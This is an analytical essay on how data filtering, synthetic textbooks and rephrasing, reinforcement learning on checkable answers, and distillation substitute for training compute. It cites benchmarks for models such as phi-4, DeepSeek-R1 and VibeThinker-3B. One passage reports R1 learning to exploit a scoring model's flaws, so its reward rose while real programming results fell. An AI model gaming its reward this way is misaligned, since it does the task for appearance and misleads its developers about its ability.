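At equal compute, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on MMLU when trained on the filtered text and 37.3% when trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset. A longer DataComp run reached 64%, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. Part of the difference in compute comes from Meta's decision to train a small model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio in the DataComp run. The DataComp model was also weaker at code and mathematics. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain its MMLU score, because a smaller run scored slightly higher when the researchers removed overlapping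 passages and retrained it.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, took the selection further by ranking web pages by how closely they resemble practice questions from standard tests. The researchers trained over 500 models and found a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over the DataComp text, or 4.7 over the web text before selection. Models trained this way did best on the chosen tests but lost some broader abilities. When the researchers selected pages to match 39 other tests, the models still did at least as well on the original tests as models trained on the DataComp text. So Millidge is right that matching the tests produces a good part of the gain, but some of the improvement carries over to tests the researchers didn't target.

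### Textbooks written by models

Filtering can only select from existing pages. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate new training material for phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. They argued that most code on the web is poor training material because it depends on other files, is poorly documented or does nothing interesting.

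In "Textbooks Are All You Need", GPT-4 graded about 100,000 code samples for educational value, and a classifier trained on those grades selected 6 billion tokens from 35 billion. A test model with 350 million parameters scored 17.7% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, after training on the selected code. The same model scored 12.2% when trained on the unfiltered code, even with more than twice as much training. Adding under a billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5 to the selected code raised the score to 20.1%.

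The full phi-1 trained on this material for about eight passes, using around 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and scored 29% on HumanEval. Fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, then raised the score to 51%. StarCoder, a contemporary open model, scored 34% after using over 200 times as much compute. But the exercises asked for short Python functions, as HumanEval does, whereas StarCoder's developers wanted a model for many programming languages. The comparison therefore shows how little compute a developer needs to train a specialist model, but not how much it would take to replace StarCoder.

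Microsoft then extended the approach to general knowledge with phi-1.5. Its developers chose 20,000 topics to guide the writing of about 20 billion tokens of training text, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). They found that choosing topics and spotting gaps took skill and repeated attempts as well as computing power.

By late 2024 the phi models took far more compute to train than the first one had. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. Its training took roughly 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as phi-1's but only about a ninth as much as Llama 3-70B's. Phi-4 beat the later Llama 3.3-70B on graduate-level science questions, 56% to 49%, and did well on mathematics contests held after Microsoft had collected the training data. On SimpleQA, a test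 of short factual questions, it scored 3%, compared with 21% for the Llama model.

These scores also reflect post-training, but a separate experiment suggests that the data matters too. Abdin and colleagues pre-trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with phi-4's predecessor, whose training text included web pages. The synthetic-only model scored 12 points higher on HumanEval but nearly 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Synthetic text can set out reasoning in small, orderly steps, but it can't easily supply all the minor facts found on the web.

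Developers have since moved towards rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing pages more clearly or as questions and answers. This keeps the facts and variety of the originals, and a small model can do it. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI reports little further benefit from using a model with more than 3 billion parameters to do the rephrasing. It also found that simple summaries of web pages worked as well as textbooks a model had written from scratch, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from packing more information into each token.

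DatologyAI, which sells data preparation as a service, claims that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its rephrased text needs 7.7 times fewer tokens to match one trained on RedPajama, an ordinary web dataset, and 2.7 times fewer to match one trained on Nvidia's rephrased text. The comparison with Nvidia's text is fairer, because RedPajama has had little curation and DatologyAI started from better pages.

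In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic training data at Meta with over 1,000 models. In the longer runs, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were worse. The web text was unfiltered, so a good filter might have produced part of the same gain. Synthetic text was also less useful for larger models than for longer runs, according to formulas they fitted to models of up to 3 billion parameters.

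Large training runs now commonly include synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large's 20-trillion-token training mix, mostly by rephrasing web pages.

### Data as a second route

These savings are good evidence for the substitution claim. Whether they also support the independence claim depends on how much compute the data work uses and how long that work can continue.

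Generating text can take a lot of compute or a little, depending on the model that writes it. A model uses about two operations per parameter to write a token, a third of what it takes to train on one. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. At that size, writing 1.2 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as much as training phi-1 itself, not counting the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5. A 3-billion-parameter model could read and rephrase 8 trillion tokens with about 10²³ FLOP. That is 3% of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

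Applying a small classifier takes little compute, but finding a good one requires many training runs. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. About 20 runs at their standard 7-billion-parameter scale would have used as much compute as their final model. They could do much of the work on 1.4-billion-parameter models, which used a twenty-fourth of the compute and ranked ten datasets in nearly the same order as the 7-billion-parameter models did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that automated researchers could do much of this testing, which could speed up progress on data. Automated researchers would still need compute for every run.

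The supply of text is a harder limit. The filtered DataComp set contains 3.8 trillion tokens, while Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion. Reaching that total with the DataComp set alone would take more than nine passes, and repetition brings diminishing returns after roughly four. Developers of large models therefore have to accept lower-quality pages, find new sources or generate text.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that, with enough compute, it may be best not to filter training data at all. They trained models on small samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of those samples, making as many passes over the text as helped each model. On a sample of 670 million tokens, small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any of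 the five filtered versions. Large models also gained from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

The advantage of filtering therefore seems to shrink as compute grows, whereas the gains from some architectures grow. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their whole 240-trillion-token crawl would beat using a standard filter only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs. They tested only ordinary dense models without synthetic text, and most of their results are for loss.

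It is less clear how much developers should relax their filters before then. The Apple study suggests keeping the best 3% of pages at 10²⁰ FLOP and the best 30% at 10²³, but the 30% figure is an extrapolation, because the study's largest runs used 10²² FLOP. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend with compute after allowing for noise, and suggests that the extrapolation explains why the two studies disagree.

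Filtering can save a lot of compute once, but it cannot keep doing so indefinitely. The Apple method's full gain of 4.7x over unselected text equals about 17 months of progress at 3x a year. Most of the text that Patel and Han tested came from the same source, Common Crawl, so the gains they measured came largely from selecting better parts of a fixed stock, and each improvement leaves less room for the next. Rephrasing lets developers get more out of the same pages and may keep doing so for some years. But it adds few facts that were not already in the page or in the model that rewrites it, so continued progress from data would eventually depend on new information from people, experiments or stronger models.

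## What post-training adds, and what small models take from large ones

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, usually with a small fraction of the compute that run used. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about 5% more chip-hours. Such gains support the substitution claim, but how strongly depends on whether the total includes compute for the base model, the longer answers and any larger model that supplied examples.

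### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a finished model and converts their benefits into compute-equivalent gains. It also covers methods other than post-training, such as improving prompts and adding programs that let a model use tools or check its work.

The estimates come from other researchers' published results, in which a small model that used a technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower limit on the gain. In one case, researchers had a version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems and trained a copy of it to predict which were right. For each new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one that the copy rated highest. With this method, a model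 with 6 billion parameters beat an ordinary fine-tuned model with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the copy took only 0.05% of the pre-training compute, but each answer took 200 times as much compute as before.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
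| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Rating 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier tests; over 67 on harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, using human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

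Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Some of the estimates are surely too high. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a fitted curve gave an estimate that training on cleaned papers and taking a vote among many answers helped as much as 1.2 million times more training compute. A factor that large mostly means that extra pre-training barely helped on that test.

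The baselines were sometimes weak too. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning relies on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule calls for 20, so the model's size helped less than it could have. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models. Their estimates also left out human labour. One technique took only 0.001% of the training compute but required people to check 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over 1,000 hours at five seconds a step.

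### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a more general method. DeepSeek trained V3's base model by trial and error on questions whose answers a program could check. A maths answer had to match the reference answer, and code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, but gave it no examples of good reasoning. The result was R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1.

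At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

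DeepSeek also limited the size of each update and added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group makes this network unnecessary. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning, so the main advantage of group scoring is that it saves memory and compute.

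R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 steps of training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers became much longer, with more checking and revision, and its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in the run. Part of the improvement therefore came from using more compute for each answer.

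R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1 (79.2%). V3, the finished chat model, had scored 39.2%. V3's score is a fairer baseline than the base model's 15.6% because V3 had also been through post-training. However, some of that training used reasoning from an earlier R1-type model.

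DeepSeek reports 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning examples. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. That figure excludes V3's pre-training, which cost about eighteen times as much, and preliminary experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters.

Before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million. It assumed 65,536 answers per step, but DeepSeek used only 512. Epoch also expected the chips to work much more efficiently than they did, and this error partly offset the first. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch inferred, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 0.2% of V3's pre-training compute, yet it took almost 4% as many chip-hours, because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity for arithmetic unused. A FLOP count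 can therefore make reinforcement learning look much cheaper than it is.

### The value of reasoning training

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from this kind of training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1. They then calculated the gain by dividing that amount by the compute used for GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI probably built o1 on.

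On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. Across GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME, the estimates were on the order of 10, and the added training compute was probably less than 20%. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave a central estimate of about 10, with results ranging from 1 to 100. A factor of 10 equals a year of progress at Anson Ho's best guess for the overall rate.

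Users can turn off Claude 3.7's extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of the training from the effect of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

These estimates depend on guesses about which models are related. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 with added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The larger GPT models in the fitted curve also had improvements besides size, so the true gain from reasoning may be larger.

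Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts reinforcement learning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". But a reasoning model can match a larger model that lacks this training, and the ratio of their compute on a given test is meaningful. His objection is stronger when the ratio is very large, because there isn't enough text for a pre-training run thousands of times larger than today's, so nobody could choose that run instead.

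### The need for a good base model

Reinforcement learning works much better on a model that is already capable, because the model must sometimes find a right answer before it can learn from one. If every question is equally hard, a model that is right 15.6% of the time, as V3's base model is on AIME, will produce at least one right answer in 93% of groups of 16 attempts. A model that is right 0.5% of the time will do so in only 8% of groups, so it will learn nothing from most of its training compute.

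DeepSeek similarly reports that V3's pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The $294,000 was therefore the cost of improving an expensive model. A company without such a model would have to train one or download someone else's.

### Moving compute from training to use

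Longer answers can eventually use up the compute that a developer saved in training. Suppose a developer has a model like V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, and wants the benefit of ten times the pre-training compute. The developer could do the larger run, and by the Chinchilla rule the new model would have about 3.2 times as many active parameters. Or the developer could train the existing model to reason, which we assume makes its answers 10 times as long.

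If ordinary answers are 500 tokens long, the larger model needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each and the reasoning model needs 3.7 × 10¹⁴. The reasoning model saves about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, and its extra compute per answer would use up that saving after around 120 billion answers. A research group with a few thousand hard problems would keep nearly all of the saving, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might not, unless it used long reasoning only for the questions that need it.

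*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds this pattern across many tests. Much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks required models that cost more to run. But the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so the higher running cost may not last long. Prices also reflect better chips and stronger competition, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall came from using less compute.

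### How reinforcement learning scales

R1's training shows how much room reinforcement learning had to grow in early 2025. DeepSeek could have used 19 times as many chip-hours for it before matching the number used to train V3. That would have taken about five months if the chip-hours had grown tenfold every four months, the rate Epoch cited when comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5.

Progress has not slowed since then. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI later estimated a steady rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because leading developers have put less effort into models without it.

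If reasoning training had given a single jump, the pace should have fallen back afterwards, and it has not. But developers increased reinforcement learning compute by large multiples over these two years. We would expect a straight line on the index if each further gain required several times more compute, as in pre-training. We cannot confirm this from the index, because developers were also improving their base models and data.

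DeepSeek's results show why reinforcement learning might come to need more compute. R1-Zero's accuracy on the easier MATH problems soon levelled off at 90% to 95%, while its accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 55% to 90%. Once a model can solve nearly all its practice questions, most groups of answers it generates for a question are all correct and it learns nothing from them, so the developer must find harder questions. These usually need longer answers, and the model gets only one grade for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, whereas in pre-training it gets feedback on every token. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at it.

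Many useful tasks also lack a reliable way to check answers. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek used another model to score R1's answers, and R1 learned to exploit the scoring model's flaws. R1's reward kept rising while its results in programming contests got worse, a problem that more compute would not have solved. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of scoring only in the last 400 steps of training.

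In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to turn compute into data. The developer generates many attempts, keeps the good ones and trains the model to produce more like them. He adds that companies must first buy demonstrations from human experts in each field, because the model needs some chance of success to begin with. On this account, the gains depend on both compute and expert labour, so they can't all be credited to a better algorithm.

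### How distillation works

A developer can avoid much of this work by training on the output of a model that has already learned the skill. In its original form, distillation trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 30%, the student can learn that both were reasonable.

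In 2019, for example, the company Hugging Face released DistilBERT, which has 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, Google's BERT, but kept about 97% of BERT's performance on a set of language-understanding tests.

People now also use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training on text that another model wrote. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of them were reasoning problems, for which it kept only correct solutions. It fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. A note in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that the six models learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes only fine-tuning on text. The difference matters because anyone who can obtain a model's written reasoning can fine-tune another model on it.

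The table gives the scores for the four smaller Qwen students listed by Epoch, with R1, V3 and GPT-4o from DeepSeek's paper for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
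| V3 | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far below it on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. Smaller students kept less of R1's ability, and they lost much more on some tests than on others.

The fine-tuning itself took very little compute. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter student on them two or three times took around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 0.1% of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Alibaba's Qwen team used to pre-train Qwen2.5-32B.

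### Whose compute to count

Qwen2.5-32B took slightly more compute to pre-train than DeepSeek-V3. The largest Qwen student therefore used more training compute than R1, even without counting the teacher's compute, and did worse on all three tests. It has fewer total parameters and is easier to run, but it isn't an example of doing more with less training.

The 7-billion-parameter student is a better case. If its base model was also trained on at least 18 trillion tokens, that training took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute behind R1. Adding all of V3's pre-training brings the total to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than R1's. If V3's compute is instead divided equally among the six students, the total for this one is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of R1's.

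The right count depends on the question. A company that wants a good small model today needs to count only the compute for generating examples and for its own training, because DeepSeek has already trained R1 and lets anyone download it. This is the right basis for estimating how quickly rivals can catch up. Someone asking whether the field could have reached the same ability with less compute must count all the compute used to train the teacher, since the examples would not exist without it. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students is reasonable for comparing how much compute different models required, but the result depends on how many students there are.

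The estimated gain can depend greatly on whether the larger model's training compute is counted. Davidson and colleagues' survey covers fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations, a technique taken from Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They credit the technique with a gain of about 10, because Orca roughly matched ChatGPT with a tenth of the compute. But outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, over 200 times as much as Orca.

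Teacher models have often learned from other models themselves. DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. V3's post-training then drew on an earlier reasoning model. A complete account of the compute behind V3 would have to trace these links back through several companies, most of which do not publish how much compute they use.

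### Catching up by copying

Patel argues that copying explains why companies behind the leaders catch up so quickly. Rivals can get good training data by sending questions to a public model and collecting its replies, but the replies don't reveal small improvements in architecture or training. If those improvements mattered most, he says, catching up would be harder than it is.

The lag is short. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. An earlier estimate of its was three months and 7 points. At 14 points a year, however, 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress, so the lag may be longer than four months. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects also warns that one widely used index may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

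There is evidence of large-scale copying. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained around 10,000 tokens, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, over 20 times what DeepSeek used to train its student models. Fast Company Middle East reports that somebody prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times in an apparent attempt to copy its reasoning.

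But methods spread quickly too, so a short lag doesn't show that data matters more. Researchers change jobs, talk to one another and read published papers. R1-Zero learned to reason through trial and error only months after OpenAI had shown that such models were possible. An academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details.

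*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how far copying can compensate for having a tenth of the compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argues that a technique narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer company more. Leading companies can also adopt published methods, so these help both sides, but training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps the company that is behind.

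Epoch's evidence suggests that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. Models distilled from R1 reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute, and their MATH scores with orders of magnitude less. The saving looks smaller for broader ability. The open model OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini comes close to GPT-5 in users' votes, losing about 56% to 44%, but does noticeably worse on some other tests. Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. Epoch admits that the evidence is thin, and a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the result.

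Followers also lose time. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival made further progress. SemiAnalysis finds that in each generation, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model of that generation. But the leader has usually released something better by then, so this trend does not mean that open models are about to pass the frontier.

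Patel's account implies that a follower that wanted to pass the leader would need better data than the leader can provide, so it would have to hire experts, build practice tasks and pay for reinforcement learning. Epoch thinks the follower would need new methods or more compute of its own. Copying the leader would still help, because a company that spends less to match an earlier frontier model has more left to improve on it. But if leaders stopped improving because their compute had stopped growing, followers could save money this way only until they caught up, when they would have no stronger model to learn from.

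## Whether the matches hold outside maths, code and puzzles

The smallest model trained on R1's answers did far better than GPT-4o on competition mathematics but far worse on science questions. Other models trained on small budgets are uneven in the same way.

### VibeThinker-3B

In June 2026 the Chinese company Sina Weibo released a model with 3 billion parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that it matches models hundreds of times larger on contest mathematics. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming that Alibaba had pre-trained, and did only post-training themselves.

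The developers began with maths and programming problems that had checkable answers, rewrote them into new problems, and had stronger models write several solutions to each. They fine-tuned the base model on this material for five passes, then for two more on only the long solutions to hard problems, those that their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at least three times out of four.

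Reinforcement learning followed, first on maths, then on code, then on science questions. The method resembles DeepSeek's group scoring but gives the most weight to problems the model solves about half the time. An extra maths stage slightly raised the reward for short correct answers and lowered it for long ones. Xu and colleagues then collected correct solutions from each stage and fine-tuned a single model on them, favouring solutions to which this model still assigned low probability. A last round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow instructions.

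The table compares the result with those of a model of similar size and three much larger ones. AIME and IMO-AnswerBench are maths tests, LiveCodeBench and OJBench are programming tests, and GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the graduate-level science test GPQA.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
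| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

AIME barely separates these large models any more. It has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and all three large models score within one problem of VibeThinker. The other tests separate the models better. On OJBench, VibeThinker trails the three large models by about 10, 16 and 20 points, almost as much as on GPQA Diamond (12, 17 and 22).

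Raschka cautions in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that Sina measured its own model's scores but took its rivals' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so the conditions may differ. He also separates the ordinary scores from a higher set obtained with more compute per question. To get the higher scores, the model writes 32 solutions, picks out five key claims in each and tries to refute them. A solution with one failed claim gets a weight of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, in the final vote. This method raises the AIME score to 97.1 but the GPQA Diamond score only to 72.9.

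Parameter counts exaggerate the saving in training compute. If Alibaba trained the small base model on the same 18 trillion tokens as Qwen2.5-32B, pre-training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as GPT-3 and a tenth of what DeepSeek used for V3, the model from which it developed V3.2. A tenfold saving is still large, but it is much smaller than the 224-fold difference in parameters. The tenfold figure also leaves out post-training, for which Sina gives no chip-hours, and the compute for the unnamed models that wrote the solutions.

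### New contests, familiar problems

A small model could score well because its training data contained the test questions. Xu and colleagues removed overlapping text, then tested VibeThinker-3B on eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that training had finished by then. The model wrote programs that passed every hidden test in 123 of 128 attempts, or 96.1%, compared with 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

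The 128 attempts cover only 32 problems, with four tries at each. Four of the five failures came in one contest, where several larger models also failed exactly four times, so a single hard problem may account for those four. Still, the model can't have memorised problems that didn't exist when it was trained, so its results are good evidence that it learned to solve such problems.

The contests are weaker evidence of general programming ability. Xu and colleagues call them an "out-of-distribution" test, but the problems, like much of the training data, require short, self-contained programs. GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, scored only 76.6% on the contests despite beating VibeThinker on LiveCodeBench and OJBench. Most paid programming involves large existing codebases and tools, and Raschka notes that, according to Sina's documentation, VibeThinker was not trained for tool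 use or agentic programming.

### Reasoning and knowledge

Xu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that solving a checkable problem relies on a few reusable skills, such as searching, testing conditions and correcting errors, which a small network can hold. Factual knowledge, however, consists of many separate items, and a network needs more parameters to store more of them. Their earlier model fits this account. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that it scored 46.7 on GPQA, 20 to 40 points behind the leading models.

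The hypothesis would be wrong about knowledge if a small model could recall obscure facts as well as a large one without looking them up. It would be wrong about reasoning if small models, trained equally well, kept falling behind on harder problems that require few facts. The OJBench gap may be an early sign of that, although more training on difficult programming problems might close it.

GPQA Diamond is a poor test for separating knowledge from reasoning because it mixes the two. Reasoning training raised DeepSeek's score from 59.1 with V3 to 71.5 with R1, which has the same number of parameters. VibeThinker scores nearly as high as R1 and looks weak only beside newer models. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker but scores six points higher, so some of VibeThinker's shortfall must come from its base model and training data rather than its size.

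A cleaner test would use questions whose answers nobody can work out by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses 1,400 of them, including questions about the founding years of obscure institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

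Newer models were hardly any better at factual recall than older ones of the same size. Li estimates an improvement of 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed for factual recall had fallen as quickly as it has for other abilities, he would have expected about 1.29 points a month. Earlier experiments suggest a reason. They found that networks store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold at most 750 megabytes of facts, while one with 671 billion can hold about 168 gigabytes.

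Li's method probably exaggerates the relationship with model size. He dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which builds some of the expected pattern into the test. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* disputes his use of the questions to estimate the size of closed models, including a figure of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Replying as bojieli, he conceded that the method cannot yet estimate those sizes reliably. The trend among open models does not depend on those estimates, but it needs confirmation with better questions.

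Limited capacity explains only some factual errors. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* finds that many factual errors in frontier models are failures to recall facts the model has stored. Better training could therefore improve factual answers without adding parameters, at least until the model can recall most of what it has stored.

Limits on parameters and limits on training compute are partly separate. In Li's data, the total size of a mixture-of-experts model predicted its knowledge better than the number of parameters active for each token. A developer can therefore add room for facts without a proportional rise in compute per token, as DeepSeek did with V3. But training still takes compute, because the facts must appear in the training data, often many times. Li cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters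 and 100 passes over the data.

### Puzzle specialists

Some models match larger ones with far less compute than VibeThinker, but only on puzzles. The best-known puzzle test is ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver may submit two answers.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and only two layers. It keeps a draft answer, y, and a set of working notes, z, and repeatedly revises both. For a puzzle x, one cycle is:

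z ← net(x, y, z), six times

y ← net(y, z), once

The model runs three cycles in each round of improvement and up to 16 rounds, so reusing its two layers gives it an effective depth of up to 672 layers. This reuse allows a long calculation with few parameters, which helps because a larger network overfits when there are few examples. On hard Sudokus, with 1,000 training puzzles, four layers did worse than two (79.5% against 87.4%), though Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the length of the calculation about the same.

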